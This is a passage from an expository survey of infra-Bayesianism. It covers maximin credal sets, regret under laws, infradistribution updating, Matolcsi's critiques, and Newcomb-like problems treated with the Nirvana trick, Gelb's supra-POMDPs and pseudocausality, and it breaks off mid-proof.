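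The agent finds each option's lowest expected payoff over the set and picks the option for which this is highest. With at most 25 red balls, the lowest expected payoff is 75 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar on black and zero for one that pays 1 dollar on red. The agent would therefore prefer the black ticket to a sure 70 cents, and a sure cent to the red ticket. Adding mixtures of two distributions already in the set never changes the choice, because expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture's expected payoff is never below the lower of the two.

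Economists have long used this maximin rule. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which axioms about a person's preferences are equivalent to it. Kosoy says she had heard only vaguely of this work, known as imprecise probability, when she had the idea, and that her new contribution was to connect it to reinforcement learning and generalize it. Statisticians have made a similar connection for prediction. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) applies credal sets to machine-learning models whose data in use differ from their training data. It infers the set from several training samples and proves bounds on the model's error, but it does not cover agents whose actions affect what happens next.

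### Knowing only the even bits

Kosoy's standard example of partial knowledge is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. The odd bits might, for instance, encode which computer programs eventually halt. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to the even bits being 0. This set allows any behavior of the odd bits, so the agent doesn't need to model what produces them.

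Suppose the agent can either guess each bit before it appears, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass and earn a certain 0.6. Under this hypothesis its best policy is to guess 0 on even bits and pass on odd ones, which guarantees an average of 0.8 per step. Filan asked why a Bayesian could not just average over the set. The average is a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If those probabilities strongly favor 1, the Bayesian will guess 1 each time, even though the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that any odd bit will be 1.

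However, the best-known Bayesian predictor, Solomonoff's, can learn this particular pattern. It weights all computable hypotheses by simplicity, and Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that it becomes nearly certain of the even bits, whatever the odd bits are. They left open what happens when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi cites their paper and argues for infra-Bayesianism on the grounds that such results should not be hard to prove, since people learn that stoves burn without first acquiring a probability distribution over the rest of the universe.

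An agent that acts needs a hypothesis that also covers its own behavior. An environment and a policy together determine a distribution over complete histories, so a set of environments gives a set of distributions for each policy. Kosoy and Appel took this function from policies to sets of distributions as the basic object, because different sets of environments can amount to the same hypothesis. They first called it a belief function and later a law, written $\Lambda$. Suppose an agent picks action 0 or 1 and sees outcome 0 or 1. In one environment the outcome is always 0, and in another it is always 1. Adding a third environment, where the outcome copies the action, does not change the law, because whichever action the agent takes, one of the original two would have produced the same history. Laws can also describe environments that respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem.

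The policies here are deterministic. An agent can randomize by consulting a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment and may be biased, broken or visible to others. Kosoy and Appel did not want to assume that every agent has a private source of true randomness, which no physical machine is sure to have.

### Regret under a law

Murphy is the imagined adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst distribution that the law allows. For rewards $r_t$ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ under a law and its regret are

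$$V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)=\min_{m\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_m\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_\gamma(\pi',\Lambda)-V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)$$

As with incomplete models, the agent's regret is measured against the reward of someone who knows the law but nothing more about the world. In the guessing game, that person gets 0.8 per step, so an agent that gets 0.8 has no regret, even though someone who could foresee every bit would get 1.

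Vinayak Pathak suggested keeping classical regret, which compares the agent with someone who knows the exact environment, and using the credal set only to express uncertainty about which environment that is. Kosoy replied that this does not address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. In the guessing game, for example, the law allows every possible sequence of odd bits, and no policy can come within 0.2 per step of perfect foresight on all of them. Classical regret therefore never goes to zero, so the even bits would not count as learnable by that standard.

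The agent does not know which law holds, so it has a prior $\zeta$ over a list of laws $\Lambda_0,\Lambda_1,\dots$, and its infra-Bayesian regret is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{IBReg}_\gamma(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_i \zeta(\Lambda_i)\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda_i)$$

An infra-Bayes-optimal policy minimizes this average. One always exists, because a change to a policy that affects only the far future changes its value only slightly. As in the theorem about Bayes-optimal policies, if some family of policies learns every law on the list, and the prior gives each law some weight, then infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn every law too.

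The *proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* shows why this holds even for an infinite list. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small number, say 0.01. The weights add up to 1, so all the laws after some point, perhaps after the first 50, have a combined weight of at most 0.005. These laws add at most 0.005 to the average, because no regret exceeds 1. A family that learns the list has regret below 0.005 on each of the first 50 laws once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so its infra-Bayesian regret is below 0.01. The same argument works for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so the infra-Bayesian regret goes to zero. The rest of the proof is the same as in the classical case.

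If the true environment satisfies any law on the list, the agent will in the long run get at least what it could have guaranteed if it had known that law from the start. But the theorem doesn't identify which lists are learnable, and it gives no rate of learning. Later work on regret bounds studies that rate. Traps rule out learning here just as they did for incomplete models.

Matolcsi proves that laws of the simplest kind, called infra-bandits, are always learnable. In an infra-bandit, each action has its own credal set of possible observations, and Murphy picks from that set afresh at every step. The agent plays the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Suppose the bird's right lever again pays about 90 seeds in its first 100 uses and then stops, while the left one gives at least 0.6 per step. The patient bird would stay on the right lever, but this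 one leaves after about 150 uses, when that lever's average falls below 0.6. By then it has 90 seeds, as many as the left lever guarantees over 150 steps. Murphy can delay the switch only by giving the bird more seeds.

Kosoy extended the result to laws with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does, a condition that excludes traps.

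### Why the agent cannot just condition

The incomplete models of 2018 are enough for everything so far if the agent chooses its whole policy at the start and sticks to it. A problem arises if it reconsiders after an observation. A Bayesian agent conditions by discarding the possibilities that did not happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Conditioning each distribution in a credal set separately, which is the obvious extension, can reverse the agent's earlier choice.

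Suppose that L or R happens first. R pays 1 and ends the game. After L, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if X happens and a sure 0.35. The agent's credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures:

| | L and X | L and not X | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Distribution 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Beforehand, planning to bet is worth 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 under distribution 1 and 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 under distribution 2, so it guarantees 0.75. Planning to take the sure payment is worth 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.675 under distribution 1 and 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.80 = 0.87 under distribution 2, so it guarantees 0.675. The agent plans to bet because that guarantee is higher.

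Then L happens. Conditioning on L gives X a probability of 0.5 under distribution 1 and 0.25 under distribution 2. The bet now guarantees only 0.25, less than the sure 0.35, so the agent abandons its plan. The agent changes its mind because Murphy's position has changed, not because it learned anything surprising about X. Before the game, choosing distribution 2 meant giving the agent an 80% chance of R and its full payment. Once the agent has forgotten about R, Murphy can choose distribution 2 for its low chance of X without also giving the agent that chance of full payment.

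Kosoy and Appel remedy this by keeping information that conditioning discards. For each distribution, the agent keeps the unrescaled mass on L and a constant equal to R's contribution to the expected value. Distribution 1 becomes masses of 0.25 and 0.25 with a constant of 0.50, and distribution 2 becomes masses of 0.05 and 0.15 with a constant of 0.80. The guarantees are again 0.75 for the bet and 0.675 for the sure payment, so the agent keeps to its plan.

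To put these numbers back on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent subtracts the lowest score it could end up with, 0.50, and divides by the range of scores still possible, also 0.50. Distribution 1 then has masses 0.5 and 0.5 and no constant, and distribution 2 has masses 0.1 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.6.

| Value after L | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning separately: bet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
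| Conditioning separately: sure payment | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Infra-Bayesian update: bet | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Infra-Bayesian update: sure payment | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

In general, the agent holds a set $H$ of pairs $(m,b)$. Here $m$ spreads some mass over the outcomes, which need not add up to 1, and $b$ is a constant. The value of a payoff function $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_H(f)=\min_{(m,b)\in H}\big(m(f)+b\big)$$

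where $m(f)$ is the sum of the payoffs weighted by $m$. Let $g$ be what the agent gets if the observed event $L$ does not happen, and write $[f,g]$ for the payoff that equals $f$ on $L$ and $g$ elsewhere. The update is

$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\frac{1}{P}\Big(m|_L,\;\; b+m([0,g])-\mathbb{E}_H([0,g])\Big),\qquad P=\mathbb{E}_H([1,g])-\mathbb{E}_H([0,g])$$

with $m|_L$ the part of $m$ that lies on $L$. If $H$ is a single probability distribution, $g$ cancels out and this is ordinary conditioning. A lone distribution adds the same amount to every option for the branch that did not happen, so a Bayesian can safely forget it. With several distributions the amounts differ, and forgetting them changes the ranking.

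The agent's choice after L therefore depends on what R would have paid. If R had paid nothing, the bet would have guaranteed 0.05 beforehand and the sure payment 0.07, so the agent would have planned to take the sure payment. The choice can also depend on what the agent would have done after R, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a coin. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no idea which environment it is in.

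Now suppose the coin shows heads. Either answer could earn 0 or 1, so conditioning gives no reason to prefer one. If the agent would have said "tails" to a tail, that half of the game is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding "heads" brings the totals to 1 and 0.25, and adding "tails" brings them to 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better guarantee. An agent that would have said "heads" to a tail has 0 and 0.25 from that half, so "heads" is better. To be consistent, the agent therefore has to know what it would have done, and what that was worth, in situations it will never face. For a small agent in a large world, this is part of the burden that Demski and Garrabrant saw in updateless decision theory, whose agents must foresee everything at the start.

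In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler defined an update rule for maximin preferences that depends on the payoffs outside the observed event. Kosoy and Appel built this dependence into the beliefs themselves and applied it to agents that learn.

### Infradistributions

The updated set is no longer a credal set, because each member is now a pair of a scaled probability distribution and an added constant. Kosoy and Appel call the more general object an infradistribution. They require it to be closed and convex, and to assign 0 to the payoff function that is 0 everywhere and 1 to the one that is 1 everywhere. They also add every pair that could never be the worst case, so two infradistributions are identical exactly when they assign the same value to every payoff function. A credal set is the special case in which every pair that can be the worst case has a scale of 1 and a constant of 0.

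Kosoy prefers an equivalent description in terms of expected values. A probability distribution assigns expected values linearly, so the value of a fifty-fifty mixture of two payoffs is the average of their values. An infradistribution also assigns values to payoffs, but it only has to be concave, so a mixture is worth at least the average. In the urn of unknown composition, a ticket on red guarantees 0 and so does a ticket on black, but half of each guarantees 0.5. Apart from some conditions on continuity and scale, infradistributions correspond exactly to the concave rules that never lower the value when the payoffs rise. Much of ordinary probability theory has a counterpart in this form, which is one reason Kosoy finds it more elegant.

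A prior over several infradistributions also updates much as in Bayes' theorem. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by $P$, the range still at stake under that hypothesis. In the example with L and R, $P$ was 0.5. If the agent began with equal weights on that hypothesis and on an ordinary distribution that gave L a probability of 0.25, the weights after L would be two to one in favor of the first. A hypothesis under which the agent's choices no longer matter gets $P=0$ and drops out, so the agent keeps acting on hypotheses under which it can still achieve something.

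### Is Murphy too pessimistic?

Most people who encounter the maximin rule object that it is absurdly pessimistic. A person can be unable to predict the weather, the traffic or other people without expecting the worst from all of them at once. An agent that always expected the worst would never leave the house, because it might have a stroke at any moment.

Kosoy answers that Murphy works inside each hypothesis separately, and the agent has a prior over many hypotheses. One of these can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. If that limit is correct, the agent learns the hypothesis and plans accordingly. She says the agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable.

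For example, suppose the agent in the guessing game also considers a law under which each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever came before. Under this law, guessing 1 on the odd bits guarantees 0.7 on each, compared with 0.6 for passing, and raises the overall guarantee from 0.8 to 0.85. A policy that learns both laws tries guessing on some odd bits, continues if it is right often enough, and otherwise goes back to passing. If the odd bits are unpredictable, these trial guesses take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's lifetime.

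Using the worst case also turns a hypothesis into a guarantee, which assuming the best case could not do. Averaging over the possibilities would require a distribution over them, which leads back to the false certainty that the world is easy to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent has to assume only that the world has some simple properties it can exploit. Kosoy suggests imagining a prior over detailed hypotheses that would take far too much computation to use, and replacing each with an easily computed law that roughly describes it. The agent then assigns probabilities to the laws and assumes the worst case only for the details they leave out.

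This is a good reply to the objection that the agent is paralyzed by fear, but it depends on how well the laws in the prior describe the world. If the bits are 1 more often than chance and no law in the prior describes this, the agent is not guaranteed to exploit it. Matolcsi's examples are about worlds where things go better than any of the agent's laws can explain.

### What low regret leaves open

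Matolcsi concluded in 2023 that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. His examples are variations on the policy described earlier that plays the worse of two actions while the observations alternate. That policy learns the class of ordinary bandits, and he asks whether low infra-Bayesian regret rules it out.

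Suppose each step brings a good observation, worth 0.8, or a bad one, worth 0, and the better action adds 0.2. The observations alternate whatever the agent does. The flawed policy takes the worse action and earns an average of 0.4 per step, while a sensible policy earns 0.6. If the agent's hypotheses are infra-bandits, the flaw still causes almost no regret. Under some of these hypotheses, Murphy can't choose bad observations at will, and the alternating pattern soon breaks by chance. Under the others, Murphy can send a bad observation every time, which limits even the best policy to 0.2 per step. He has no reason to alternate, because that would give even the flawed policy 0.4. Low regret therefore only requires the agent to handle observations that Murphy might have a reason to choose.

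A richer hypothesis class can remove a flaw without containing the exact pattern that triggers it. Matolcsi considers a sequence with one value at the square-free positions, those not divisible by any square above 1, and another value elsewhere. No law with finitely many states generates this sequence. Suppose the observations are bad at square-free positions, about 61% of the total, and good at the rest. A policy that plays the worse action whenever it sees this pattern earns about 0.31 per step. Now add a simple law under which every position divisible by 4 or 9 must be good and Murphy controls the others. If Murphy makes all the others bad, a sensible policy still earns 0.47 per step. Against the flawed policy, Murphy does better by producing the square-free pattern, which the law allows. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of about 0.15 per step under this law, so an agent that learns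 the law can't have the flaw. A classical learner gets no such protection from a hypothesis that is only roughly right.

Matolcsi thinks the main hope of the theory is that a class of laws small enough to fit inside an agent might come close enough to every environment the agent will meet. He is skeptical that anyone will be able to say precisely which environments those are, and explains his wider doubts in a companion essay, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.

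Choosing the infra-Bayes-optimal policy, instead of any policy with low regret, doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the observations spell out a message in Morse code, which promises a long run of good observations if the agent plays the worse action until a certain step. The promise is false, and at that step a new message contains an apology and another promise. An agent may have a prior in which such messages are very unlikely unless the promise is true. Such an agent reasons that a Murphy free to choose the observations would have made them all bad, so the message must come from a law that also binds him to keep the promise. It complies again and again, for a substantial fraction of its effective lifespan. Each promised reward is a limited time away, so none of the laws involved needs to contain a trap. A prior that favors simple laws might prevent this, but Matolcsi points out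 that a simplicity prior might prevent it in the classical theory too.

His best-known example is a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching it always burns. On a bad day it avoids the stove, since everything it can't explain is as unpleasant as it expected. If the rain stops, it can still suppose that Murphy is luring it to the stove. But if it then finds a coin in its pocket, the sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not offer both as a lure, and no law in its class accounts for them. Low regret then no longer limits what the agent does, and it might touch the stove.

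An obvious fix is to add laws under which events unrelated to the stove reduce the agent's reward by at most some amount on average. Matolcsi points out that this requires choosing a period for the average. If the period is a fixed number of steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck eventually violates the law, however large that number is. If it is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on the discount $\gamma$, and learnability fails. In his example, the stove burns the agent for a number of touches proportional to the agent's expected lifespan and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent could test this law only by getting burned for, say, half its life.

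Kosoy replied that the agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances in ways that must have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring. It had been burned many times, and only unexplained good luck had removed the guarantee. Kosoy accepted that a low regret bound does not exclude the behavior. But she thought natural algorithms would not show it, because they follow the best policy for some still-plausible hypothesis and would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis favored it. She was more hopeful about the missing class of laws. She argued that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works, and fails only for reasons related to P ≠ NP. The success of deep learning across many domains suggests to her that a prior both rich and tractable exists.

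Kosoy also proposed a stronger requirement, that agents settle on policies that remain optimal when Murphy's control is slightly noisy. Suppose an agent knows nothing about its environment, a good observation is worth far more than the choice of action, and action *a* is slightly better than action *b*. Always playing *a* is optimal, but so is playing *a* and switching to *b* after a good observation, because in the worst case there are no good observations. With slight noise, good observations do occur, and only the policy of always playing *a* remains optimal. Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal, because a vague law and a more specific one can both be true of the same world, and in general no policy is optimal for both. In some worlds that fit the vague law, playing *b* causes the good observations. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove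 occasionally, since it can never be sure that doing so has no good effect somewhere else.

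## 2020 to 2025: Newcomb-like problems and the condition that they be learnable

Kosoy remarked in 2018 that AIXI would learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. AIXI has no built-in knowledge that the predictor fills the boxes before the choice, so it would learn to predict that taking one box causes the money to appear. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proved that many standard learning algorithms cannot settle on one box if they keep experimenting. Both claims are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different predictors.

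### Predicting the act or the policy

Suppose first that the predictor foresees each choice separately and is right 99% of the time. The payoff then depends only on the current action, so this is an ordinary environment, and a learner that tries both actions finds that taking one box pays more. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that most versions of Newcomb's problem are like this.

Their own predictor knows the player's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. They consider this more realistic for AI, because a program can act almost randomly even though anyone with its source code can work out the odds. If the player takes one box with probability $p$, the opaque box is full with probability $p$, whatever the player does in that round. With the usual payoffs, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ on average and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000$. The policy as a whole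 earns $1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000(1-p)$ on average, which is highest when the player always takes one box.

Suppose a player takes one box in 99% of rounds and both boxes in the other 1%. The opaque box is full 99% of the time, so taking one box earns 990,000 dollars on average and taking both earns 991,000. The player notices the extra 1,000 and switches to taking both boxes in 99% of rounds. The opaque box is then full only 1% of the time, and the averages fall to 10,000 and 11,000. Taking both still earns 1,000 more, so the player never switches back, although its average earnings have dropped from 990,010 dollars to 10,990.

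Bell and colleagues call an environment of this kind a Newcomblike decision process. Its rewards and state transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action. Their paper studies value-based learners such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

Their main theorem uses an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In symbols, let $q_\pi(a\mid s)$ be the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while following $\pi$. The condition is

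$$\{a:\pi(a\mid s)>0\}\subseteq\arg\max_a q_\pi(a\mid s)$$

for every state $s$ under consideration. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor of policies, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Suppose a learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate, and it chooses the best-looking action with a probability that goes to 1. The theorem states that the limit is then strongly ratifiable on every state the learner visits infinitely often. If the limit neglected a better action, accurate estimates would eventually reveal this and the learner would move away.

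A learner must keep trying every action indefinitely to estimate them all accurately. If it stops trying one, it may keep a false estimate of that action, and Bell and colleagues prove only that the policy it converges to is weakly ratifiable, meaning that the actions it does take are all equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner can end up one-boxing if it gives up on two-boxing early enough, but its success would be luck.

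Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveler can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts the traveler's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find the traveler. The only strongly ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that almost always takes the action it currently rates best, with rare experiments, never chooses evenly, so its policy cannot converge. Learners that spread their choices more smoothly did reach the right mixture in simulations of a similar problem, provided they moved slowly toward always choosing the action they rated best. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which many of these smoother learners never settle.

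The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and finds that careful days go better. Other drivers don't know which style it is using. If the company then makes every car careful, other drivers learn this and start to cut the cars off, so the experiment overestimated the value of careful driving.

In a discussion with Demski, Kosoy recognized that a predictor who responds to the probabilities with which the player acts is harder to handle than one who foresees each act, because the player can hardly learn the pattern from experience. She thought an incomplete model could describe such a predictor, but that the model would be complex and hard to learn. The later infra-Bayesian results mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent's policy is deterministic.

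### Murphy as the predictor

In 2020 Kosoy and Appel showed how to replace an environment that depends on the policy with a set of ordinary ones. The set contains one environment for every policy the predictor might have foreseen, with the prediction fixed in advance. Newcomb's problem gives two environments, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. The agent does not know which it is in, so it evaluates each policy as if an adversary, called Murphy, chose the worse environment for that policy.

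On its own, this gives the wrong answer. An agent that takes one box may find it empty, so it is guaranteed nothing, while an agent that takes both is guaranteed 1,000 dollars. The maximin rule therefore recommends taking both. Murphy can make a false prediction whenever that hurts the agent, but the real predictor never makes one.

Under the Nirvana trick, an agent that does something other than what the environment's fixed prediction specifies goes to a state called Nirvana and receives the maximum reward forever. Murphy tries to minimize the agent's reward, so he avoids any prediction that the agent's behavior would contradict.

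| | Murphy predicts one box | Murphy predicts both boxes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It needs only a hypothesis in which every prediction is possible and every false one leads to Nirvana, so it doesn't have to simulate the predictor, which may be far more complex than the agent.

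One critic complained that the trick is artificial. It adds impossible cases with an enormous reward so that the maximin rule will ignore them, which seemed to the critic no better than removing them by hand. The critic suspected that infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to the solution and only returns the answer the modeler put in. Kosoy replied that a more general kind of hypothesis makes Nirvana unnecessary, because the probability of an impossible case can then be zero.

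Brittany Gelb works out this version in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). A Newcombian problem $\nu$ is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation, based on the agent's whole policy for one round and what the agent has observed so far in that round. Each way the round can go has a loss between 0 and 1. The best policy has the lowest expected loss when the predictor foresees it correctly.

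Gelb then turns $\nu$ into a hypothesis that an infra-Bayesian agent can hold, called a supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in which the environment has a hidden state, the agent's actions change it, and the agent sees only some of it. In a supra-POMDP, a state and an action lead to a set of possibilities for the next state, and Murphy picks from the set. The hidden state here consists of a predicted policy $\pi'$ and the observations $h$ so far in the round. Murphy picks $\pi'$ at the start of each round. After that, the next observation follows

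$$T\big((\pi',h),a\big)=\begin{cases}\nu(\pi',h) & \text{if } a=\pi'(h)\\ \bot & \text{if } a\neq\pi'(h)\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction, after which every outcome has probability 0. The probabilities of the remaining histories may therefore add up to less than 1. Gelb calls such an assignment of probabilities a contribution, and interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that also includes every smaller contribution. It is closely related to the infradistribution and is stated in terms of losses.

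Murphy now tries to maximize the expected loss. A history that ends in a contradiction adds no loss, so in a single round it is as good for the agent as the best possible outcome, and Murphy has the same reason as before to predict correctly. This answers the complaint about infinite rewards. But the modeler still has to write the rule that a false prediction is a contradiction, so this does not remove the suspicion that the modeler supplies the solution.

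### Blackmail and the counterfactual mugger

XOR blackmail is a problem in which evidential decision theory does badly. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, writes a letter claiming that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if the claim is true.

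An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays after getting the letter, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But paying doesn't remove termites, and an owner known to pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases where the house is sound. Such an owner loses an average of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,990 dollars, while an owner who refuses, as causal decision theory correctly recommends, loses an average of 10,000.

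In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it asks the player for 100 dollars. After tails, it gives the player 10,000 dollars, but only if the player would have paid after heads. Someone who has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, compared with zero for refusing.

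The next table shows the average result of each policy under each of Murphy's two predictions. A contradiction counts as the best result in the problem, which is 0 for the blackmail and 10,000 for the mugging.

| Policy | Murphy predicts correctly | Murphy predicts the other policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: pay | −10,990 | 0 | −10,990 |
| Blackmail: refuse | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
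| Mugging: pay | 4,950 | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

For example, suppose Murphy predicts that a player who would pay the mugger will refuse. The player gets nothing after tails, but after heads the player pays, which contradicts the prediction and is worth 10,000. The average of 5,000 is slightly better for the player than the result of a correct prediction, so Murphy predicts correctly.

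The infra-Bayesian agent refuses the blackmailer, pays the mugger and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, which is the best policy in each case. It pays the mugger even after seeing heads, because its update rule preserves the value of what would have happened after tails. An evidential agent that updates in the ordinary way discards that value. Infra-Bayesian and evidential decision theory are hard to tell apart on Newcomb's problem alone, since ignoring the cases where the predictor is wrong leads to taking one box under either theory.

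In a 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves paradoxes such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. There is one well-known exception.

### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see what is in both boxes. The predictor, Omega, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the player would take that box alone on seeing it full. The player sees the contents before choosing, so a policy must specify what to do both when the second box is full and when it is empty.

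| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one box if full | Murphy predicts both if full, one if empty | Murphy predicts both either way | Guarantee | With a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box either way | 1,000,000 | 0 | contradiction | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| One if empty, both if full | contradiction | 0 | contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| Both if empty, one if full | 1,000,000 | contradiction | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
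| Both either way | contradiction | contradiction | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two policies share the best guaranteed payoff, 1,000 dollars. One of them would earn a million from the real Omega, but the agent has no reason to prefer it. Murphy can predict that the agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, and leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can never show that the prediction was wrong. In Gelb's terms, an agent with low regret under this hypothesis can take either one box or both when the box is full, because it learns to expect an empty one.

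Pseudocausality rules out problems of this type. Roughly, the environment may depend on the policy only through choices that the agent has some chance of facing. For the exact definition, let $\operatorname{supp}(\nu^\pi)$ be the set of histories that can occur when the agent follows $\pi$ and the predictor foresees this. Let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories in which every action is one that $\pi^*$ would have taken. A problem $\nu$ is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

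$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu^\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi\text{ is also optimal}$$

The condition requires a bad policy to have some chance of doing something the good policy would not have done. In the transparent problem, a player who always takes both boxes sees that the second is empty, takes both and leaves with 1,000 dollars. The good policy, which takes both only when the second box is empty, would have done the same. Always taking both is far from optimal, so the condition fails.

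The exact definition of pseudocausality covers more problems than the rough one. Suppose Omega instead leaves the second box empty only if it foresees that the player would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty, and both boxes if it is full. Omega then always fills the box, and the player leaves with 1,001,000 dollars. The outcome depends on what the player would do on seeing an empty box, which never happens under this policy. The problem is still pseudocausal, because every worse policy leads to some action that the best one would not have taken. The infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy here.

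The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle is a more lifelike failure. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and can tell whether the man would pay for the ride once safely in town. The driver leaves behind anyone who would refuse. A man who would refuse therefore never reaches town, and everything he does is consistent with being willing to pay. Kosoy and Appel's most general kind of hypothesis can still represent the problem, but translating it into the pseudocausal form can change its meaning.

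Adding a little noise restores the condition. Suppose that when Omega predicts the player would take both boxes on seeing the second box full, it fills that box anyway with probability $\varepsilon$. Murphy can still make this prediction falsely about a player who would take only the full box, but each time there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the box is full and the player contradicts the prediction by taking it alone. After $n$ such rounds, the probability of no contradiction is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 37% after 100 rounds and about 0.004% after 1,000. Only outcomes without a contradiction count toward the loss, so Murphy gains almost nothing from a long run of false predictions. He can still make a few without losing much probability, but their share of the rounds shrinks as the game gets longer.

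If a player always takes both boxes, however, Murphy predicts correctly in every round, and the player averages about 11,000 dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore learns, over enough rounds, to take only the full box. In a single round, the two policies still have the same guarantee, even with noise. An infinite reward in Nirvana would break this tie, since any chance of it would deter Murphy. But regret as defined so far requires bounded rewards, and an agent that could receive infinite rewards cannot compare its options by how much it would lose.

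### What the optimality theorem establishes

Gelb's theorem covers every pseudocausal problem. Let $M_\nu$ be the supra-POMDP constructed from $\nu$, and let $L_\gamma$ be the average loss over an endless series of rounds, discounted by $\gamma$. Then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big|\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{M_\nu^\pi}[L_\gamma]-\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[L_\gamma]\Big|=0$$

and any family of policies that is optimal for $M_\nu$ in the limit is also optimal for $\nu$ in the limit. An agent that does as well as it can against Murphy therefore does as well as it can against the actual predictor.

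In one direction, Murphy is free to predict correctly, so the agent's loss against him is at least its loss against the real predictor. For the other direction, suppose that the agent plays the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in every round. By pseudocausality, any false prediction that would make $\pi^*$ lose more than it should has a positive probability of leading to a contradiction. There are finitely many predictions, so some $\alpha<1$ bounds the probability that a round with such a prediction produces no contradiction.

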